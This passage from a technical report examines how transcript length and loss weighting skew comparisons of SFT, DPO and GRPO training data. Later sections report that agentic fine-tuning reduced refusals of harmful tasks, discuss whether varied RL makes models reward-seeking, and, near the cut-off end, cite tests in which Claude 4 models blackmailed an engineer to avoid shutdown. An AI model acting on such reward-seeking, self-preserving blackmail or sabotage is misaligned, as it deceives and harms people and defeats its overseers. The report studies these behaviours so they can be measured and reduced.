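| *Occamy-1.0* | Long-horizon simulations | 923 | 95,800 (mean) |
| *IdeaTrail* | Scientific ideas | 1,170 | About 116,000 (mean) |

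These lengths include tool output, so they are a poor measure of how much of each transcript enters the loss. The search and programming collections that Peng and colleagues describe each hold about 10.5 billion tokens. Masking tool output and instructions leaves 22.5% of the programming tokens in the loss but only 9.8% of the search tokens, because web pages take up so much of a search transcript. If the two collections were matched on processed tokens, the programming data would supply 2.3 times as many supervised tokens as the search data. In *SoFT* (2026), 7.3 million of 53.6 million agent tokens (14%) are supervised. That project removed the reasoning from its transcripts, which lowers the percentage.

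### A safety dataset that stays the same size

Adding agent data also reduces the weight of everything else in the mixture. Suppose a developer trains on 9,000 conversations from A and 500 short conversations in which the assistant declines a harmful request, each with 200 supervised tokens. The developer then adds transcripts from B without changing the refusals.

| Transcripts added | Refusals' share of conversations | Share with square-root weighting | Share of supervised tokens |
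|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 0.87% |
| 5,000 | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 0.71% | 0.15% |

With 10,000 transcripts, the refusals' share of conversations halves, but their share of supervised tokens falls by a factor of 12.

The training run also gets longer, which partly offsets the drop in the refusals' share. At 64 conversations per batch, one pass takes 148 steps without transcripts and 305 with 10,000 of them. The refusals' total weight over the run is their share multiplied by the number of steps. Under a per-conversation loss, this total stays at 7.8 steps' worth no matter how many transcripts the mixture includes. Under a per-token loss, it drops from about 2.7 steps' worth to 0.5. Even if the total stays constant, the effect might not, since the extra updates from transcripts may undo some of what the model learned from the refusals.

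If the resulting model refuses fewer harmful requests, the transcripts may have taught it to comply, or they may have reduced the refusals' share of the loss. A control run can separate these explanations by replacing the transcripts with 10,000 long responses of another kind, such as reports, with 6,000 supervised tokens each. This keeps the numbers of conversations, supervised tokens and steps the same as in the original run. If refusals fall by the same amount, the agent content was probably not responsible. The researcher can also multiply the loss on the refusals by about 12, which restores their original share without repeating any data.

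### What a transcript trains the model to do

A transcript usually opens with instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task. The model then reasons, calls a tool and reads the output, over and over, until it gives a final answer. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, split the loss on the model's own tokens into two parts. For a transcript with *k* turns,

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{k-1} \mathcal{L}(r_t, a_t)}_{\text{choosing the next action}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(r_k, y)}_{\text{giving the final answer}}$$

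where *r_t* is the model's reasoning in turn *t*, *a_t* is its tool call and *y* is the final answer. In a transcript with 50 turns, 49 of the 50 terms train the model to pick its next action.

Su and colleagues argue that this leaves a "supervision blind spot", where the model gets a lot of practice reacting to the latest tool output and very little combining evidence from distant turns. Their method gathers the tool outputs from a finished transcript into one long document, shuffles them, and trains the model to answer the original question directly. After training on 10,802 such examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking improved from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find a particular item among many similar ones in a long conversation. It also improved from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a long list.

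These gains are relative to the model before training, so they don't show how well ordinary fine-tuning on the same transcripts would have done. Su and colleagues also claim that the training signal from the final answer weakens as it passes back through many turns. That is less certain, because a transformer can attend directly from its final answer to any earlier tool output. The argument from the number of loss terms is firmer, and it matters for alignment data. If a dataset is meant to teach an agent to report its work honestly, the relevant text may be almost entirely in the final answer, and a per-token loss gives that answer very little weight.

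Developers also mask or remove parts of what the model wrote, so the same files can yield different numbers of supervised tokens:

- When a task outgrows the model's context window, the software that runs the agent may replace the earlier history with a summary. The Accio Team keeps that summary and the replayed history as context but leaves both out of the loss.
- In *AgentOmnia* (2026), Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team keeps only the reasoning that follows the user's last message and deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. This matches what the model will have in its context when people use it.
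- *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which trains agents to propose scientific hypotheses, restricts the loss to outputs that an attribution procedure credits. Only 2,432 of 13,269 valid transcripts contained any such output.

### When the length limit removes the decision

Transcripts are the examples most likely to exceed a training run's maximum sequence length. Suppose a transcript from B is 40,000 tokens long and the agent stops to ask for permission at token 36,000. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the trainer cuts off the last 18% of the transcript, including the request for permission. The remaining text shows an agent working through a task without asking anyone, and most of the transcript's supervised tokens are still in the loss. The researcher might conclude that the dataset does not teach restraint, although the model was never trained on the part that would have taught it.

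Truncation is most likely to remove the final answer because it always comes last. In *Davinci-Tool*, 3.15% of the transcripts exceed 32,768 tokens, and the default training software truncates them. In *IdeaTrail*, the full record, including tool definitions and formatting, exceeds 64,000 tokens for 98.5% of transcripts and 128,000 for 29.7%. The message text alone exceeds those lengths for only 70% and 5.6%, so a researcher who checks only the text could badly underestimate how many transcripts the trainer will truncate.

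The Accio Team drops transcripts that exceed its limit of 131,072 tokens. This avoids training on half-finished tasks, but it removes the longest tasks from the dataset. Evidence from mathematics suggests that removing long examples can reduce accuracy, and that length is a poor guide to which examples to discard. When Li, Xi and colleagues (*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, 2026) removed the longest 20% of the reasoning traces from their training data, average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.5% to 44.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead removed the 20% with the most frequent jumps to a new idea, accuracy rose to 59.4% and 51.2%, respectively.

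*LiteResearcher* avoided truncation by setting a limit of 64,000 tokens, well above its longest transcript of about 45,000. When memory does not allow this, a researcher can count how many of the decisive turns remain after truncation and report that number for each dataset.

### Share of tokens and share of influence

B contains 53% of the supervised tokens, but it may not cause 53% of the change in the model, because predictable tokens add little to the gradient.

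Li and colleagues measured how common low-loss tokens are in long reasoning. They collected DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss-120b's solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned other models on each set. Before training, about 55% of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions already had a loss below 0.1, and after training about 75% did. The tokens with high loss were often words that begin a new step, such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Thus".

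Training loss was much lower on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions (0.2 to 0.3) than on the gpt-oss-120b solutions (about 0.6), but models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions did worse. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.5% accuracy after training on them and 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. The loss on the key words was similar for both sets, at 1.53 and 1.78 after training. Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect, because the DeepSeek-R1 solutions contained more routine tokens, which lowered the average loss. Agent transcripts may show the same effect because they contain many repeated commands and file names, but this experiment covered only mathematical reasoning.

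A short calculation shows why tokens with low loss matter less. The model turns a list of scores, one for each possible token, into probabilities. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores has a total absolute size of

$$2(1 - p) = 2\left(1 - e^{-\ell}\right)$$

where ℓ is the loss on that token. A token with a loss of 1.5 therefore pushes on the scores about eight times as hard as one with a loss of 0.1, and nearly 80 times as hard as one with a loss of 0.01.

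As an invented example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to 75% of B's supervised tokens and 40% of A's, and 0.5 to the rest. B would then supply 53% of the tokens but only 33% of the total push. The size of the push is still only a rough guide to how much the model changes, because pushes can add up or cancel. Thousands of routine tokens that all nudge the model towards the same habit could change it more than a few surprising tokens that pull in different directions.

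Measuring influence directly requires gradients. A researcher can take a mixed batch and compute each dataset's contribution to its gradient separately. If *g_s* is the contribution from dataset *s*, already multiplied by its weight in the loss, and *g* is the sum over all datasets, then

$$\text{share}_s = \frac{g_s \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

gives shares that add up to 1. Comparing only the gradient norms, meaning the lengths of the contributions, is simpler but ignores their directions. For example, in a model with two weights, A might contribute (3, 0) and B (−1, 2). Their norms are 3 and 2.2, which would suggest that B has 43% of the influence. But B partly works against A, and the formula gives it 25%. With Adam, the researcher should compare the contributions after the optimizer has rescaled them, since those determine how the weights move.

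A dataset's share of the update, even when correct, does not measure whether the dataset improves the behaviour of interest. To estimate that, the researcher can replace *g* in the dot product with the gradient of the loss on held-out good responses, such as well-judged refusals. LESS selects examples in a similar way. The estimate holds only for small steps, so the final check is to train with and without the dataset.

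For *AgentOmnia*, Huawei Cloud's team was concerned that the largest sources would dominate training, so it fine-tuned a model on each source separately and recorded how much data the model needed before its validation score levelled off. The team then allocated the 53,000 training examples in proportion to those amounts. This accounts for how quickly a model learns from each source, which a token count does not. But a source may have a different effect in a mixture than alone, and an alignment researcher would need to measure when the model's conduct levels off, which may happen after its task performance does.

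### Weighting by token, turn or transcript

The choice of which unit to weight equally affects both B's share of the mixture and how much a single decision counts. The table assumes that every conversation in A has one reply and every transcript in B has 50 turns. It also assumes that in one turn of each transcript, the agent uses 50 tokens to ask for permission.

| Unit with equal weight | Share of the loss from B | Share from B's requests for permission |
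|---|---|---|
| Token | 53% | 0.44% |
| Conversation | 10% | 0.08% |
| Conversation, with equal turns inside it | 10% | 0.20% |
| Turn | 85% | 1.7% |
| Token, with only the requests supervised in B | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Conversation, with only the requests supervised in B | 10% | 10% |

As in the earlier example, weighting each conversation equally gives the requests for permission even less weight than a per-token loss does. Weighting each turn equally raises their share, but B then makes up 85% of the loss. Masking everything in B except the requests and weighting each conversation equally gives the requests the most weight.

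Splitting each transcript into one example per turn has nearly the same effect as weighting by turn. The mixture would then contain 59,000 examples, 50,000 of them from B, and one pass at 64 examples per batch would take 922 steps instead of 156. If each example repeats the earlier turns, training on one transcript means processing about 1 million tokens instead of 40,000. A developer might still split transcripts if the model's conversation format deletes earlier reasoning, because a single long sequence would train the model on a history it won't see in use. The Accio Team avoids this mismatch by preserving reasoning across turns.

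In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested weights between the token and turn extremes for on-policy distillation. In this method, a small student model attempts a task, a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every token the student writes, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The loss differs from the SFT loss because it measures the gap between the two models, but it involves the same choice of how to average.

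In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent carries out chores through text commands, the first turn accounted for about a quarter of the total loss. The last third of the turns that could be measured reliably accounted for only 3.6% early in training and 4.5% late. That share was low because only about a fifth of the attempts lasted that long, and the loss per token in those turns was less than half of what it was in the early turns.

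To shift weight towards later turns, Zhou and colleagues give turn *t* the weight

$$q_t = (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{n_t}{\sum_j n_j} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}$$

where *n_t* is the number of tokens the model wrote in that turn and *T* is the number of turns. When λ = 0, every token counts equally, and when λ = 1, every turn does. They raise λ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, because estimates for the deepest turns are unreliable at first. In a transcript from B, the turn with the request for permission would have 0.8% of the transcript's weight at the start, 1.4% halfway through and 2% at the end.

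| Weighting | ALFWorld score | Deepest third's share of the loss, early / middle / late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 83.0 | 3.2% / 0.7% / 1.2% |
| Equal turns | 85.0 | 29.9% / 32.0% / 31.9% |
| Gradual shift from tokens to turns | 85.1 | 12.8% / 21.6% / 27.7% |

Each score averages the last four evaluations of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Weighting by turn raised the score by about 2 points, while the difference between the gradual shift and equal turns throughout is too small to be meaningful. Even the 2-point gain is uncertain, because the score with equal tokens varied by 1.7 points (one standard deviation) across those four evaluations. Results could also differ for SFT, because its transcripts are fixed demonstrations, so later turns don't disappear when the student fails early.

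Zhou and colleagues also explain why a low loss in a late turn is hard to interpret. After many turns, the earlier text may largely determine the next tokens, for example when an agent is stuck in a loop. If the context forces a fraction φ of the next-token probability, the measured gap between student and teacher is at most 1 − φ times their disagreement over the rest. If φ is 0.9, even a strong disagreement about what to do next would shrink to a tenth of its size or less. In ALFWorld, failed attempts often had a lower loss than successful ones, especially in later turns. A researcher who weights turns by their loss could therefore neglect the decisions that matter most.

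NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a reinforcement-learning method that selects turns more directly. The method reuses SFT transcripts but trains only on turns where the model is uncertain about its next action.

### Agent data and refusals

Like general instruction data, harmless agent tasks can make a model less safe. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on web tasks raised its success rate on harmless tasks by 20%, but also raised its completion rate on harmful tasks by 38% and lowered its refusal rate by 24%. Fine-tuning Gemini-2.0-flash on programming data similarly increased completed attacks by 28% and reduced refusals by 17%. After the web training, the Llama model was much more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with tokens that start the task. The first few tokens of a reply can therefore determine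 whether the model refuses, even in a long transcript.

Adding refusals to the agent data can prevent this. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for one pass on AgentAlign, 18,749 examples that combine refusals of harmful agent tasks with transcripts of harmless tool use. At the start of an interaction, the model's safety rate rose from 44.1% to 91.4% on one test and from 60.8% to 100% on another. The model also became less useful at ordinary tasks, so some of the safety gain may come from it doing less overall.

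None of these experiments isolates the effect of transcript length. The web and programming experiments compare each model before and after training, and the AgentAlign experiment uses one fixed mixture. They show that agent data can increase or reduce refusals. They cannot show whether long transcripts do more harm than short ones, or how many refusals a developer needs to add as the agent data grows.

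To test the effect of transcript length, two models could each train on the 500 refusals and 9,000 conversations from A. One would also train on 1,000 long transcripts with 6,000 supervised tokens each, and the other on 10,000 short transcripts with 600 each, from similar tasks with the same tools. Both mixtures would have 11.5 million supervised tokens, 0.87% of them from the refusals. If every batch had the same number of supervised tokens, both models would also take the same number of training steps. Under a per-token loss, a difference in refusals between the two models would then suggest an effect of transcript length, or of some other difference between long and short tasks. Repeating both runs with a tenth as many transcripts would raise the refusals' share to 1.6% and show how much the amount of agent data matters.

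## Comparing data for preference training and reinforcement learning

After SFT, developers often continue with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, or with reinforcement learning. Researchers compare preference datasets and sets of reinforcement learning tasks much as they compare SFT datasets, and length again complicates the comparison. In preference training, the relevant measure is the difference in length between the two responses in a pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so researchers can't know their lengths before the run starts.

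### Length within preference pairs

A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \sum_{t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by raising *r* for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

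Because *r* is a sum over tokens, the same small change at every token adds up to more in a longer response. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The sums are 3 and 1, so the margin in the loss is 2 in favour of the preferred response, even though the change per token is the same in both. If the lengths were swapped, the margin of 2 would favour the rejected response.

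The length-normalized alternative replaces each sum with an average:

$$\bar r(y) = \frac{r(y)}{|y|}$$

Both averages in the example are 0.01, so the margin is zero. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β usually has to be larger. Even with normalization, if annotators preferred the longer response in most pairs, the model can still learn to write longer replies, for instance by giving less probability to the token that ends a reply.

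Two preference datasets can match on the number of pairs, tokens and gradient steps and still push reply length in opposite directions. For example, preferred responses could average 300 tokens and rejected ones 100 in one dataset, and these averages could be reversed in the other. Researchers should report the mean lengths of preferred and rejected responses separately. They can also compare subsets in which the length gap within pairs is the same.

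### When the model writes its own training text

In reinforcement learning, the dataset is a set of tasks, each with a way to score an attempt. The trainer samples several responses to a task from the current model, scores them, and updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A response may be a short answer or an agent's trajectory, which is the sequence of actions it takes in one attempt. The model generates the text used to compute the loss, so that text changes as the model learns.

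For example, a researcher might compare a set of advice tasks with a set of agent tasks. Each run has 100 updates, and each update uses 16 tasks with 8 responses per task. The advice responses grow steadily from 500 to 1,000 tokens as the model learns to cover more risks, while the agent trajectories shrink steadily from 6,000 to 3,000 tokens as the model learns to finish sooner. Each run uses 12,800 responses, but the advice run generates 9.6 million tokens and the agent run generates 57.6 million. The agent trajectories are 12 times as long as the advice responses at the start and 3 times as long at the end.

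If the researcher instead stopped the agent run at 9.6 million tokens, it would get only 13 updates and end before the trajectories had become much shorter. Nobody could have calculated that number of updates in advance, because it depends on how fast the agent learns.

| Matched on | Question | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | How much does each task that someone wrote contribute? | Responses per task, tokens, updates |
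| Sampled responses | How much does each attempt contribute? | Tokens, tool calls, updates |
| Generated tokens | How much does each token the model writes contribute? | Tasks, responses, updates |
| Updates | How much does each change to the weights contribute? | Tokens, tool calls, computing time |

Most comparisons train on each dataset for the same number of updates. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, but warned that matching updates does not equalize generated tokens, interactions with the environment or computation.

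### GRPO and tasks without a signal

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. It judges each response against the others for the same task. If response *i* gets reward *R_i*, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation *s*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model, a critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes GRPO as a way to save resources by doing without a critic.

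When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 8 contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, a group of eight responses has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when *p* is 0.5, but only a 34% chance when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95. Two sets of tasks can therefore use the same number of responses and updates while one supplies about three times as many of these informative groups. The set that gives worse results may be too hard or too easy for that model.

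DAPO, a variant from 2025, addresses this with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed outcomes. Each update then uses the same number of informative groups, but the number of responses sampled to find them varies. Filling a batch with 16 such groups takes about 129 responses at *p* = 0.5 and about 380 at *p* = 0.05. Comparisons between methods need the same caution. According to Verma's summary, DAPO's developers reported that it beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on a mathematics competition with half the steps, but this does not necessarily mean it sampled half as much text.

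### How averaging changes the penalty on length

The trainer also has to combine the tokens of all the responses, as in SFT. Leaving out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the update follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where *G* is the number of responses in the group, *n_i* the length of response *i*, and *o_{i,t}* its token *t*. The original GRPO averages within each response and then across responses, so w_i = 1/(G n_i). DAPO averages over all tokens, so w_i is 1 divided by the total length of the responses. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, divides by a fixed length *C*, so w_i = 1/(GC).

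Suppose a group has one right answer of 200 tokens and one wrong answer of 2,000. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The table uses a fixed length of 4,000. (Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by *s*, which would halve the numbers in its row.)

| Averaging | Weight of a token in the right answer | Weight of a token in the wrong answer | Whole right answer | Whole wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
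| Per response (GRPO) | +0.0025 | −0.00025 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Per token (DAPO) | +0.00045 | −0.00045 | +0.09 | −0.91 |
| Fixed length (Dr. GRPO) | +0.000125 | −0.000125 | +0.025 | −0.25 |

With per-response averaging, a wrong answer of 200 tokens would have had a weight of −0.0025 on each token, and one ten times as long would have had a tenth of that penalty per token. If the group's mean and standard deviation are treated as fixed, the average update is the gradient of the expected value of *A/n*, the advantage divided by the response's length. Training therefore favors short right answers and long wrong ones, which gives a model that rarely solves its tasks an incentive to write longer and longer wrong answers.

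Dividing by a fixed length removes this incentive, because the score is then just the advantage. Per-token averaging gives the same ratio between the two answers, but its divisor grows with the length of the responses in the batch, so each token weighs less when the responses are long.

This affects comparisons of datasets because sets of tasks differ in difficulty. Under the original GRPO, a hard set of honesty tasks could make a model write longer responses than an easy set would, even if the tasks didn't call for them. A researcher might then attribute the extra length to the tasks' content when the averaging caused it.

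### Splitting trajectories into steps

An agent trajectory with many turns can be longer than the context the trainer can handle. Many trainers therefore make each turn a separate training example, or row, with a shortened history as context. The trajectory still has only one outcome, but it now occupies as many rows as it had turns.

Zhang and colleagues studied the consequences in November 2026. In their example, the same checkpoint attempted a household task in ALFWorld twice. One attempt succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The failed attempt supplied 78.1% of the rows and 79.5% of the tokens.

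The extra rows distort the reward statistics if the trainer computes them over rows. The mean reward of the pair is 0.5, but the mean over 64 rows is 14/64, or 0.22. In general, with *n_i* rows and outcome *y_i* for trajectory *i*,

$$\mu_{\text{row}} - \mu_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_i, y_i)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}$$

The mean shifts when long attempts tend to have different outcomes from short ones. The extra tokens also distort the loss if the trainer averages per token. A similar covariance, between a trajectory's token count and its average loss per token, gives the size of this distortion, which has the same form as the gradient-accumulation error described earlier.

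Outcome-Mass Alignment corrects each distortion separately. Outcome Alignment counts every trajectory's outcome once when computing the mean and standard deviation. Mass Alignment applies per-sequence normalization to whole trajectories, so that each has the same total weight. Treating the example pair as a complete group gives these weights:

| Corrections | Advantage of the success | Advantage of the failure | Total weight of the success | Total weight of the failure |
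|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.89 | −0.53 | +0.39 | −0.42 |
| Outcome Alignment only | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.21 | −0.79 |
| Mass Alignment only | +1.89 | −0.53 | +0.94 | −0.26 |
| Both | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

Without any correction, the two distortions nearly cancel. Counting the failure 50 times lowers the mean reward, which puts the rare success further above the mean and offsets the failure's larger share of the tokens. Correcting only the statistics removes this offset and leaves a large push against whatever the model did in the long failure. This is consistent with the training logs, where the average push was negative with Outcome Alignment alone, positive with Mass Alignment alone, and close to zero with both.

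### When equal weight per trajectory helped

Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO for 150 updates, each with 16 tasks and 8 trajectories per task. They used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a specified item. The table gives the percentage of validation tasks each model completed at the end of training.

| Setting | No correction | Outcome Alignment | Mass Alignment | Both |
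|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 73.4 | 38.3 | 76.6 | 82.8 |
| ALFWorld, 3B | 74.2 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| ALFWorld, 3B, mean of two more seeds | 70.3 | 66.8 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 65.6 | 58.6 | 52.3 | 70.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5B, mean of two more seeds | 47.3 | – | – | 58.2 |
| WebShop, 3B | 64.8 | – | – | 57.0 |
| WebShop with changed reward, 3B | 64.8 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

In ALFWorld, failed attempts usually run to the 50-turn limit, while successful ones end earlier. Using both corrections helped in every comparison there, but Outcome Alignment alone did worse than no correction, which is consistent with the weights in the example. In ordinary WebShop, successes and failures are closer in length, and successes are sometimes longer. Using both corrections there raised the smaller model's final score but lowered the larger model's. Even for the smaller model, average success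 over the whole run did not improve.

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues changed WebShop so that an episode could end early only on success, and gave success a much larger reward. With these changes, the two corrections together raised completion by 8.6 points. This fits the explanation that the corrections help when length and outcome are linked, but the experiment changed both the reward and the stopping rule, so it cannot isolate the effect of the link.

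In a WebShop batch whose failed and successful trajectories had almost equal token counts, every correction left the gradient nearly unchanged. In an ALFWorld batch whose failures had 8.8 times as many tokens as its successes, Mass Alignment alone made the gradient's norm five times as large, while both corrections together made it 1.6 times as large and barely changed the gradient's direction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving more influence to tasks whose failed and successful trajectories differ greatly in length, an effect that can't be seen in the gradient from a single task.

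Most of these results come from a single run evaluated on 128 validation tasks. At success rates near 75%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5 points from sampling noise alone, so the single-run gains in ALFWorld are suggestive, and much of the evidence comes from the two extra seeds. WebShop results varied even more. The uncorrected 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 65.6% of tasks in the original run and about 47% in each of the two later runs, although the later runs also used different sampling settings for validation.

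The same trainer can weight attempts differently in two sets of tasks. Suppose that in one set, an agent that asks for permission finishes early, while an agent that oversteps its permissions keeps working until the time limit. In the other set, all attempts take about the same time. Splitting attempts by turn would distort the weights in the first set and hardly affect the second. A researcher can check for this by reporting the lengths of successful and failed attempts separately for each set.

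### Turn-level normalization and tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), also from November, examines a form of GRPO that repeats a trajectory's reward for each of its turns. If trajectory *i* has reward *R_i* and *S_i* of the group's *M* turns, turn-level normalization weights its reward by its share of the turns, *q_i*:

$$q_i = \frac{S_i}{M}, \qquad \mu_{\text{turn}} = \sum_i q_i R_i, \qquad \sigma_{\text{turn}} = \sqrt{\sum_i q_i R_i^2 - \mu_{\text{turn}}^2}, \qquad A_i^{\text{turn}} = \frac{R_i - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}$$

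These are the row-based statistics from before, with one row per turn. They make the advantages add up to zero over all turns, so rewards and penalties balance if every turn has the same number of tokens. But they may not balance for a particular kind of token, such as those that make up tool calls. With rewards of 0 and 1 and per-token averaging, the total credit for tool-call tokens is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\,\sigma_{\text{turn}}}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

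where *N* is the number of tokens in the loss, and m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect trajectories. Credit is negative whenever incorrect trajectories use more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most trajectories are correct.

For example, a correct trajectory with an advantage of +1.73 might have 2 turns with 30 tool-call tokens each, and an incorrect one with an advantage of −0.58 might have 6 turns with 50 each. Before dividing by *N*, the tool calls in the correct trajectory receive 60 × 1.73 = 104 units of credit, and those in the incorrect one receive −173. Training therefore discourages tool calls overall, including calls that worked but came before a mistake in the later reasoning.

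The paper found this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems with a code tool. Accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a shrinking share of its calls ran successfully. Failed calls worsened the problem because the model tended to try again, which lengthened the trajectory and exposed the new attempts to the same penalty. Averaging per token, rather than giving each trajectory equal weight, turned the credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

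The proposed remedy, TACA, keeps the per-token average but raises the advantages of tool-call tokens by a constant when their mean is negative. It also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and continues training on tool calls from earlier correct attempts. Mean accuracy on six reasoning tests rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. Since the method has three parts, these gains do not measure the harm from normalization alone.

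An alignment dataset could cause the same problem with other actions. If an agent asks for permission mostly in long, difficult attempts that fail, training could make it ask less, even though the task designers meant to encourage asking. Adding harder tasks would strengthen the effect even if the grader's instructions stayed the same.

Recent work has not settled on one way of weighting trajectories. Zhang and colleagues favour weighting them equally and counting each outcome once, while *When Credit Turns Against Tools* lets longer trajectories keep their greater weight and corrects the credit given to particular tokens. AsyncWebRL, another 2026 method, weights trajectories in proportion to their number of turns, so that long failures are penalised more and the agent learns to finish efficiently. This is reasonable when speed matters, but a poor default when the agent ought to take time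 to check. Whatever the choice, both sets of tasks need the same rule for the loss and for the reward statistics, since changing only the loss or only the statistics can do more harm than changing neither.

### More environments at the same compute

Researchers also compare narrow and varied training. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that instead of the intended task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

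A related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to show why variety might matter. Let *z* be the level of a trait in a response and *w* the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term represents selection, which makes a trait more common if responses with it earn more reward. The other term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one version of the model to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a model's internal features during GRPO training on school mathematics. In a 20-step test with only selection at work, a feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become stronger or weaker, but not by how much.

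Suppose training divides its updates equally among *E* environments. If a general strategy has a covariance of *c* with success in every environment, its average selection is *c*. If a local skill has the same covariance in one environment and none elsewhere, its average selection is *c/E*. Going from one environment to ten doesn't change selection for the general strategy, but it gives that strategy a relative advantage because each local skill gets less practice and its selection falls to a tenth.

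"More variety" at fixed compute therefore also means "less training on each environment", and a comparison between one environment and ten cannot separate them. More runs can:

| Environments | Updates per environment | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The top two rows test the hypothesis at fixed compute. If the model with ten environments seeks reward more, the row with 10 updates on one environment shows whether brief training alone has the same effect. The last two rows repeat the comparison with ten times the compute, which gives the varied run enough practice to learn each local skill. If the learning rate is constant, checkpoints from two long runs can supply all five rows. The researcher should repeat the single-environment run with several different environments, in case one rewards the trait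 unusually strongly.

*Physics of RL* bases its hypothesis on a toy mathematical model. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very rare, and the variety required follows roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A low starting rate therefore does not guarantee safety in the toy model, but a real model may have useful general skills that compete with reward-seeking. Arithmetic, for example, also works in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

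The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model leaned further towards what its grader would reward as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Both studies compared stages of training, so neither tested whether training on more environments with the same compute makes reward-seeking more likely. The distinction between the variety of environments and the amount of training also matters for Anthropic's work with tool-augmented environments, which the next section covers.

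## What published alignment comparisons held fixed

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data Anthropic tried as a remedy. Its main measure is the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%. The table shows its rate after fine-tuning on different data.

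| Training data | Total tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
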